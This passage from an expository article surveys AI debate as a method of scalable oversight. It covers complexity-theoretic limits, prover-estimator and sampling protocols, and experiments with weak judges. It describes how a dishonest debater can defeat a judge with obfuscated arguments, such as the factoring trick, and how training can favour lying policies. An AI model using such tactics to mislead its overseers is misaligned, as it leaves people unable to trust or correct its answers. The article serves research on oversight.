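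Alice must also be extremely reliable. Suppose that she is right that the output is 0 but makes a slip at one gate. Bob points to the slip, the judge confirms it, and Bob wins with a false answer. If Alice makes a slip at one gate in a million, independently each time, her chance of a flawless list for 2²⁰ gates is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(2²⁰) ≈ 0.35.

If Bob caught every error, she would lose almost two thirds of her debates while telling the truth. To win 99% of them, she could make only about one error per 100 million gates. So a trained network can have a tiny approximation error on each step and still be a poor substitute for the honest policy.

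The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* widens the gap between the debaters and the judge. It shows that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

One half of the proof starts from the older PSPACE result, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time program on the finished debate. The new protocol shifts work from the judge to Alice, who writes out every gate of the judge's computation, and Bob points to an error as before. The other half shows that a judge who reads so few bits can't decide anything harder. A judge who reads ℓ bits per debate can look at no more than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. When ℓ is on the order of log *n*, this number is polynomial, so a polynomial-size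 table can describe everything the judge might do, and the hint can contain that table.

The same count shows that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ *n* reads, and randomizing its choices saves at most about three reads.

A transformer with polynomially many reasoning tokens can solve only problems in P. Unless P equals PSPACE, which few theorists expect, no such transformer can carry out the honest strategy for the hardest problems covered by the theorem. The judge's work on these problems still involves only a few dozen bits, so a light workload for the judge is not evidence that the debaters can do their part.

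### How far the limits reach

The limits on one-pass transformers are weaker in practice than they may sound, because they concern exact solutions for every input of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve a hard problem easily when the input is short. A tree of a million gates is only 20 levels deep, so a network with several dozen layers might evaluate it in one pass if it handled one level per layer. The same network would fail on a million gates in a row, because the longest run of dependent steps matters more here than the number of gates.

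Typical questions may also be easier than the hardest ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the highest average accuracy a shallow circuit can reach. For some tasks that no shallow circuit gets right every time, the ceiling is still close to 100%. For others, such as multiplying a long list of elements of A₅ (a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects), it is no better than guessing. The claim about A₅ must rest on an unproved separation between complexity classes, because a proof that shallow circuits fail at this task would show that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

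In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers trained to write the running product solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. When the researchers erased this chain of products before the network answered, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained without a chain did well on short lists and failed on long ones, though those with more layers handled longer lists before failing.

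He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82. This is good evidence that these models do much of their computation in the chain, but weaker evidence about what one pass could achieve. The models had been trained to rely on a chain, and a network of the same size trained to answer directly might do better.

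Worst-case theorems may describe debate better than they describe ordinary question answering, because debaters can steer toward rare errors. If Alice can evaluate 99% of a circuit's gates in one pass, Bob can steer the walk through the circuit toward the other 1%.

Some limits don't depend on unproved separations between complexity classes. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) proves that several tasks, including multiplication and deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, need chains of thought at least proportional to the length of the input. The proof assumes that each attention head attends to a single position. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel et al., 2026) uses a different simplified model, which limits how much information can reach each new token. In that model, deciding whether a path connects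 two points in a network takes a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of links. In the paper's tests, token use by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 roughly followed this pattern, and models did substantially worse when their reasoning budget was too small. Capping a debater's reasoning to save money could therefore remove the honest strategy from its policy class, even if its weights stay the same.

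A strategy may be hard to learn even if the network can represent it. Some transformers can represent the odd-or-even task in one pass, but Amiri and colleagues note that training consistently has trouble finding such a solution for long strings unless the network writes out steps. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the theory concerns what transformers can express, not what they learn.

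More reasoning steps can make up for a lack of layers, but size still matters. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that when the number of steps is any fixed power of *n*, wider networks can solve problems that narrow ones can't. More steps also can't supply a fact that is in neither the question nor the weights. For example, a debater that never learned the relevant law will not work it out from a contract by thinking longer.

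Longer chains add both honest and dishonest policies to the class, so a bigger reasoning budget can turn an honest prover into a lying one, just as a bigger network can in the F, S and O game.

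## Two debate protocols and the players they require

Cross-examination makes the critic's task easy, but only if the prover can write out its whole computation, and many arguments are too long for that. Recursive debate, as in the prime-counting example, explores only one branch of the argument. This requires much less writing, but at each split the critic has to know which of the prover's subclaims is false.

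### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) showed how a liar can exploit this. Its simplest example is a version of the false claim that RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes, is prime. A fast test can show that the number is composite without revealing its factors. A lying prover picks some number *X* and splits its claim in two: there is no factor below *X*, and there is none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these is false. But if it could always tell which one, it could repeat the question on smaller and smaller ranges until it had a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers this large.

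The prover can lie easily, because it only has to name *X* and doesn't need to know where the factors are, but the honest reply requires factoring. A critic that guessed instead would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 2^1000, because narrowing 2^1024 candidates down to one takes about a thousand halvings, and the critic would have to guess correctly at each one.

The two players could have the same capacity here. Both can run the fast test, which shows that the answer is false. The critic still loses, because refuting this lie takes far more capacity than telling it, and the critic's policy class doesn't contain the refutation. Some setting of the weights does encode the factors of this one number, although nobody knows which. If every debate used a new number, the network would need a general method of factoring, and nobody has found one that would fit.

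A judge who refused to believe long arguments of this kind would also reject many honest arguments, which look the same. In both cases the judge sees a long chain of steps, a prover who says the whole chain is sound, and a critic who says there must be a flaw somewhere. Any step the judge checks is correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to recognize and ban the factoring trick. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics questions, about icebergs or a train on a circular track, in front of human judges.

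A dishonest debater started with a false answer and found a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argued that the subclaim implied the answer, then repeated the process for the subclaim. After many rounds, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments weren't much easier to judge. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step.

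These debaters were people, and skilled networks might argue differently. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

The experiments also showed that a debater can know an answer without being able to defend it. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Likewise, a network might recognize the right answer from patterns in its training data even though no policy in its class can argue for that answer honestly. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a randomized checker with limited time can verify a single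 written proof. Theorists expect MA to be much smaller than PSPACE.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the critic is called the estimator and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover picks the next subclaim to debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and revised it in July 2026, after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The revised protocol works as follows for a yes-or-no question.

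1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The rules draw yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
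4. The rules draw one combination and work out what it implies for the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the result differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the players return to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. At the bottom level, a human judge decides whether the claim is true, and the judge's answer takes the place of the draw in step 4.

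The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. On average, step 4 rewards the prover for noticing that the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its old probability.

Suppose the liar says that a hard-to-factor number is prime. The estimator runs the fast test and puts the probability of "prime" at 0. The liar then divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The estimator doesn't know which range contains a factor, so it assumes that exactly one does and gives each the same probability. This is consistent with its first estimate, because every combination it considers possible includes at least one false subclaim.

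The liar now picks a range for which the estimator has given "no factor here" a probability of 0.9. If the liar says this is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, and wrong one time in ten and lose 0.9, so its average gain is zero. To do better, it would need some information about where the factor is, which it doesn't have.

### Stability and the main theorem

The estimator can also cheat. Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, and the estimator dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 0.7. It can justify this by claiming a 30% chance that one of the ten is false and that it can't tell which. Each subclaim then gets a probability of 0.97, so the prover can only point to an error of 0.03 in each.

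Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the claim by at most *ρε*. For the ten subclaims above, *ρ* is 10. If a claim follows from any two of three subclaims, and all three are true, *ρ* is only 1.5. In code review, an argument is stable if it has enough tests that the code is probably right even though no single test is strong evidence.

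To use this, the protocol multiplies the stakes by *ρ* at each level. Suppose there are five levels, *ρ* is 1.5, and the estimator's first probability is off by 0.3. That error earns the estimator 0.3/1.5⁶, or about 0.026, in the opening reward. To stay consistent, its probability for at least one subclaim must be off by at least 0.3/1.5. The prover picks that subclaim, and this repeats at each level. When the judge decides, the error is still at least 0.3/1.5⁵, and the estimator loses about 0.040. If it switches to accurate probabilities earlier, it loses at least as much for being inconsistent. Its error can shrink no faster than the stakes grow, so it always loses more than it gained.

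The main theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of levels. If the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument is stable, it can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, however large. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average reward to at most

*s*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *s* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and *η* is a small margin. A prover that lies on a fifth of all questions therefore gets at most 80% of the honest reward plus *η*, once it faces the right estimator.

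The second half doesn't require stability, so a liar gains nothing by making its argument unstable. But if a true claim has no stable argument, the prover may fail to earn its reward for defending it, and users lose a correct answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two halves into a statement about Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader (here the prover) commits to a policy and a follower (the estimator) then chooses its best reply. At every close approximation to such an equilibrium, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5*ε* fraction of questions correctly, where the designer picks the target error *ε*. This holds only if the prover's class contains a good enough honest policy and the estimator's class contains the replies.

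### How large the estimator must be

The theorem's estimator is a circuit in which every gate may call the prover. Ignoring a constant, its size is at most *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/*η*², where *n* is the length of the question in bits. The equilibrium result needs *η* = *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1), which gives

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² × *ρ*^(2*d*+2)/*ε*².

Each extra subclaim per split multiplies the size by a little more than 8, because the estimator has to handle all 2^*q* combinations of answers. Each extra level multiplies the size by *ρ*² and slightly increases *d*². Halving the target error quadruples the size. UK AISI lists removing one of these factors, or proving it necessary, as an open problem.

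In the earlier example of an argument with three subclaims per split, five levels and *ρ* = 1.5, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹² gates for a question of 1,000 bits and a target error of 0.05. The argument has only 3⁵ = 243 claims at the bottom, so checking them all would be much easier. The formula gives an upper bound, though, and a trained estimator might need far fewer gates. The theorem mainly describes how the estimator's size grows with depth. Each added level triples the number of bottom claims but multiplies the estimator's size by a factor that approaches 2.25. For very deep arguments, using the estimator eventually takes less computation than checking every bottom claim, but only if *ρ*² is smaller than *q*. If every subclaim has to be true, *ρ* equals *q*, and the bound grows faster than the number of bottom claims.

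The proof that such an estimator exists doesn't provide a way to build it. It describes an algorithm that starts by giving all combinations of answers the same probability. The algorithm then repeatedly looks for a test, made from calls to the prover, that can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, and adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments no such test is left, and the finished estimator only has to repeat the adjustments. But choosing each adjustment requires the true answers to the subclaims, which take exponential time to compute, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the algorithm "cannot be run".

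So a large enough class can represent a good estimator, but training would have to find it in some other way. UK AISI expects that the exponential-time step is probably necessary. It asks for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would suffice.

### How accurate the prover must be

The honest prover must determine the true answer to every subclaim and identify which of the estimator's probabilities is furthest from the truth. It may fail on at most a share *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, and its argument may be unstable on at most the same share, which is 0.44% in the example with five levels and *ρ* = 1.5. If the class contains a policy this accurate, the theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 75% of questions. It gives no guarantee if the best honest policy in the class gets every subclaim right on only 99% of questions.

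The requirement is strict because the honest reward is small. On a question it handles well, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/1.5⁶, or about 0.09. On a question that confuses the prover, the proof has to allow for a loss of up to 1. A few such losses could cancel the reward from many good questions, and a policy that lies might then do as well as the honest one. The requirement gets stricter quickly as *ρ* increases. At *ρ* = 4 and five levels, the prover may fail on only about 12 questions in a million. UK AISI asks whether a better proof could relax the accuracy requirement.

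### Two copies of one network

Developers usually plan to train a model by having it debate a copy of itself. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on the two models having equal abilities and on one of them being truthful, and they doubt that these conditions are realistic. In prover-estimator debate, equal ability is necessary but not sufficient.

It is necessary because a prover that knows more than the estimator can hide things from it. Irving wrote, in reply to a reader of his post with Brown-Cohen, that the method needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", where A is the prover and B the estimator. He expected this to hold if the two are the same model or similar ones and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or its context. He expected a much stronger prover to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. A copy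 also fits the theorem because the theorem's estimator works by calling the prover, and a copy of the prover can answer those calls itself.

Equal ability isn't enough because the estimator in the theorem is much larger than the prover. If both players have the same size limit and the prover uses all of it, the estimator that the theorem describes won't fit within the limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the largest possible prover grows with it. Gidel and colleagues' theorem had a similar weakness, since it protected a network only against much smaller opponents. But two networks with the same weights can differ in capacity if one gets more computing steps. A developer could let the estimator call the network many times for each answer and allow the prover only one call. UK AISI is looking for protocols that don't need this extra computation.

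Using a single set of weights for both roles would cause a different problem. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover's policy stays fixed while the estimator finds its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to the estimator for every update to the prover. If the two share weights, every update to the estimator also changes the prover, so the estimator is always responding to an outdated version of the prover.

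In the experiment by Guan and Hou, the two copies had separate weights, and the estimator was updated five times for each update to the prover. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, with no upward trend, and the prover stayed close to its starting policy. In one sample debate, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability of about one half, although its input included the passage. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

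In this setup, larger language models identified the true subclaims for the estimator, an advantage that the theorem's algorithm can't have in practice. But the estimator only read the debate and gave its probabilities, without the algorithm's repeated calls to the prover. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't test for obfuscation. Their results are a warning about training, but they provide little evidence about whether a copy with more computing steps could play the estimator's part.

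### A critic that samples

Li and three colleagues found a protocol that works for the same kind of argument and requires much less of the critic. The four are Brown-Cohen and the three co-authors who corrected the earlier theorem.

The prover answers the question and splits it into *q* subclaims, but now it also labels each subclaim true or false. The labels have to imply the prover's answer. If the critic then shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities explained below, and the prover has to split that one in the same way. After *d* levels, a human judge checks the last claim, and the prover wins if its label was right.

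To measure sensitivity, let *f* be the rule that turns the labels into a verdict on the claim. A sensitive block is a set of labels that would change the verdict if all of them were reversed. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* that is at least 0, in such a way that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* *ρ* is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

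*ρ* = min Σ *tᵢ*, subject to Σ *tᵢ* over *B* ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

This equals the *ρ* in the revised definition of stability. The critic picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*.

Suppose the prover's verdict on a claim is false, and let *B* be the set of subclaims it has mislabeled. Reversing those labels would make every label correct and so change the verdict, which means *B* is a sensitive block. Its weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so the critic picks a mislabeled subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ*, even without knowing which ones are mislabeled. The prover must then defend that false label, and the same argument applies at the next level. Over *d* levels, the judge catches the lie with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*.

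### Ninety-nine papers

In an example from Li and colleagues, the claim is that a statistical assumption is justified, which everyone agrees to accept if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the prover says that 66 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the prover's 66 labels are false. The labels all have the same weight, and the critic picks one at random, so its chance of picking a false one is at least 17 in 66, slightly better than 1/4. Li and colleagues round *ρ* to 4.

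The table shows how *ρ* depends on the number of papers that the prover counts as support.

| Supporting papers out of 99 | Labels that must be false if the claim is false | *ρ* | Chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50.0 | at least 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | at least 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

With 50 supporting papers, a single bad one would overturn the verdict, and the critic would have to check them all. If the rules limit *ρ* to 4, a prover with fewer than 66 papers loses automatically, even if the claim is true. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that we should distrust an argument that is so sensitive to fuzzy human judgments.

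If each paper's correctness depends in turn on 99 subclaims, and so on for five levels, there are 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom. With *ρ* at most 4 throughout, each debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates on the same question are enough to catch it with 95% probability. Each debate takes one human judgment, which adds up to a lot of work for a single question, but about three million times less than checking every claim at the bottom. Prover-estimator debate can't handle this example, because an estimator that considers every combination of 99 answers would need more than 2^297 gates.

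The protocol also stops the liar who splits a search for factors into ranges. Every range has to be free of factors, so *ρ* equals the number of ranges, and the liar can use at most four at a time. After five levels, each range still contains more than 2^1000 numbers. A judge can't check a claim about a range that large, so the liar never reaches a claim that could end the debate.

An honest prover whose only argument has this shape is stuck too. Barnes made this objection to prover-estimator debate, and it applies equally here. Barnes didn't think that protocol solved the original examples, because it rejects long arguments in which every step must hold, and many good arguments are like that. Barnes wanted a protocol that accepts a long, delicate argument when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw and rejects it when they wouldn't. A mathematician, for example, can often tell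 quickly which of several lemmas is wrong.

### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgment and see the answers. Suppose the argument has *d* levels, each split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and a checker may ask *m* questions. Then some other set of human judgments would reverse the verdict on the top claim while changing the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* questions. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 922, compared with about 3,070 for the protocol.

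The proof places the false answers where the checker asks the fewest questions. No matter how the checker divides its questions among the subclaims, some sensitive block gets at most 1/*ρ* of them. Choosing such a block at every level leads to one that gets at most 1/*ρ*^*d* of the questions. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom level are all different, because otherwise one question would settle several claims.

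The bound holds even if the checker has unlimited computing power, the full argument and the help of an honest critic. Giving the critic more capacity therefore can't get below the bound in this model, because the critic is limited by its information about human judgments. A real network might still do better, since it may have learned regularities that let it infer one judgment from others. Li and colleagues think the bound could be avoided by dropping the assumption that human judgment is a black box, or by using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover.

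### One policy, or a reply to every prover

The two guarantees differ in the order of their quantifiers. In prover-estimator debate, for every prover policy, some estimator limits the prover's reward. In the sampling protocol, a single critic policy works against every prover.

| | Recursive debate | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic has to | find the false subclaim | give probabilities the prover can't exploit | compute weights and pick at random |
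| The critic's class must contain | a solver for whatever problem the liar hides behind | a reply to each prover policy | one fixed policy |
| Cost of *d* levels | exhaustive search in the worst case | estimator size proportional to about *ρ*^(2*d*) | about *ρ*^*d* debates |
| Correct answers at equilibrium | only if the critic can find flaws | on average over questions | on each question |

A guarantee that requires a good reply to every prover is fragile when the critic has limited capacity. If the estimator's class lacks a good reply to even one dishonest policy, the prover gains by adopting that policy, and training pushes the prover towards it. Even if the class contains all the replies, training has to find a new one whenever the prover changes its policy. The 2025 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested using the prover's average reward to judge whether training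 had succeeded. But a high reward indicates honesty only if the estimator has found its best reply, which a developer can't easily check.

The sampling critic needs no learning, since for a majority vote it picks uniformly among the supporting subclaims, which an ordinary computer program can do. For a complicated rule with 99 subclaims, the number of sensitive blocks could be enormous, so designers would probably stick to rules whose weights are easy to compute. Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both players, but this needs a small qualification for the critic. In a single debate, a critic that knows where the lie is would do better by going straight to it. Random sampling wins almost surely against any liar only when the players repeat the debate often enough.

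With a critic this simple, whether honest play is representable depends almost entirely on the prover. In one debate about the 99 papers, the honest prover labels 99 subclaims at each of five levels, or 495 in total. But it doesn't know which subclaims the critic will pick, so its weights must enable it to correctly label any of the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level.

The honest prover also has to be extremely reliable. A liar may lose as few as 1 debate in 1,024. An honest prover that makes no mistakes at the upper levels but mislabels one bottom claim in 500 loses about 1 debate in 500, or twice as many. Training on wins and losses would then favor the liar, although honesty is a dominant strategy for a prover that makes no mistakes. Repeating the debate doesn't solve this. If the judge runs 3,070 debates and rejects the answer after a single loss, an honest prover that mislabels one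 bottom claim in 10,000 still fails on about a quarter of the questions. Fewer levels or a lower *ρ* would help, because both make the liar lose more often.

Chen and colleagues remove the critic. They consider robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small share *ε* of the human judgments in them change. A single prover carries out the computation and a checker tests about 1/*ε* judgments, or on the order of a hundred for *ε* = 1%, however many the computation uses. The checker uses interactive proofs, a standard tool of cryptography, to confirm that the prover did the rest correctly. Without robustness or some other special structure, the method can't work in general, because one wrong judgment could decide the result. It also needs the whole computation as an explicit circuit at the start, whereas the sampling protocol lets the prover build its argument as the debate goes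 on.

There is no critic here whose capacity could fall short. Limiting the prover's capacity even helps in the versions that use the fewest checks, because they are secure only against polynomial-time provers. A prover with enough computing power could break the cryptography and fake the proof.

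## Experiments with debaters stronger than their judges

Researchers have tested debate with real models since 2018, nearly always with a judge weaker than the debaters in some respect. The results are fairly good evidence about which judges debate helps, but much weaker evidence about whether the debaters had an honest policy that could win, because a weak judge may reject a true answer however well a debater defends it.

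### Missing information and missing ability

The judge in the 2018 digit experiment by Irving and colleagues saw only a few pixels, so it lacked information that the debaters had. A similar network given whole images would hardly have needed the debaters' help.

In many experiments with language models up to 2024, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. These experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and the judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, under these conditions. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of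 the gain probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence from the text.

A judge can also have the same information as the debaters but be a weaker model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this case on mathematics, coding and logic problems in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, and found smaller gains for debate over consultancy.

When the text is hidden from the judge, an honest debater can often win by finding the right sentence and quoting it, which takes little capacity. Winning this way doesn't show that the same debater could defend a true answer that needs a long argument.

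Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again with hidden texts. They measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other checkpoints from training. Julian Michael reported in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. These debaters differed in amount of training, so the result doesn't show what a larger or smaller network would do.

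Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) matched many debater models with many judge models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. On three sets of questions, judges with greater general capability did better, while the debaters' strength made almost no difference to how often the judge was wrong. On a fourth set, BoolQ, neither mattered much. The judge couldn't see the source articles, and the researchers prompted the debaters without training them, so the debater result is weak evidence about how well a larger debater could do with training.

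### Code and logic puzzles with a critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed the information gap. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A critic running on the same model read the solution and chose to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then read the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids.

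The main comparison was with open consultancy, where the proposer argues for its own solution and nobody replies. In another version, the judge saw the solution without any further argument. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions and is 1 for a perfect judge. A judge who agreed with every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

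The table adds figures from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account by the same researchers. The last column gives debate's gain in plain accuracy over consultancy, in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

| Debater / judge | Task | Each solves alone | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
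| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |

The size of the gap in solve rates doesn't explain where debate helped. On code, the pair with the narrowest gap, 8.5 points, gained the most, while a pair with a gap of 13.2 points gained nothing. The two logic pairs had the widest gaps of all and also gained.

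Elasky and colleagues found a better predictor of success in how much more accurately the critic told correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairs and about as good as the judge in the other two. The judges in those two pairs also tended to summarize the critic's remarks without checking them. The gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers treat their rule for predicting success as a hypothesis.

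Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it labeled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must reflect question difficulty, since critics are wrong more often on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping what the critic said.

The update added three pairs on mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate came out ahead there because consultancy misled the judge, and it did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

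A commenter on the update objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't much of an adversary, and that the method is closer to an elaborate grader than to debate. The objection seems fair for oversight, because the researchers prompted these models to argue for what they believed and never trained them to win, so nothing pushed them to win by lying.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own, so the critic's ability to spot errors limited the judge's score. In the two failures, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. But prompting a model reveals only the policy that its current weights produce. The same network with different weights might classify solutions far better.

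### Obscure facts and assigned sides

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. One copy had to defend the true statement and the other the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were eight language models and 507 people without expertise in the subjects, who were spread over five experiments.

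Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. The table shows the share of correct choices for people and for six of the models when the models had not been told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
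|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Comparing debate with this baseline slightly favors debate, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and had more room to improve. A group at 41% would reach 50% just by guessing again. The debate percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after, so the final accuracy could be anywhere from just under 50% to about 68%. However, Carro and colleagues also have a second group, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it among themselves. Accuracy after the debate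 was 61.3% across both groups, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The title's description fits only the small open models in the table. All three lost accuracy, though the loss was statistically significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which ended up no more accurate than a coin flip. Every large commercial model was far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, and several had little room to improve.

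To give the models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or a false belief about the topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, both significant gains, but barely changed the accuracy of the other three commercial models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that keeps a belief its instructions gave it may just be following those instructions, unlike a person who clings to a mistaken belief.

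### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Elasky and colleagues found that debate substantially helps some weak AI judges, but Carro and colleagues found little benefit for most of theirs. The smallest judges did badly in both studies, so part of the disagreement disappears when we compare judges of similar size. Several differences in design could explain the remaining disagreement.

The critic's freedom to agree probably matters most. When a stronger model may choose its side, its choice is evidence, and a judge can gain a lot by following it. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one debater always defended the falsehood, so the judge learned nothing from the disagreement itself and had to rely on the arguments.

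The judges also had different ways to check claims. A judge can test a claim about a program by tracing an example, or a claim about a puzzle by looking at the grids. But a judge has to already know whether the United States restricted an existing supersonic market in the 1970s. Carro and colleagues hid no documents, but the debaters still had facts in their weights that some judges lacked, which is also an information gap, though a less obvious one. A short debate can't close it, because neither side can prove its facts.

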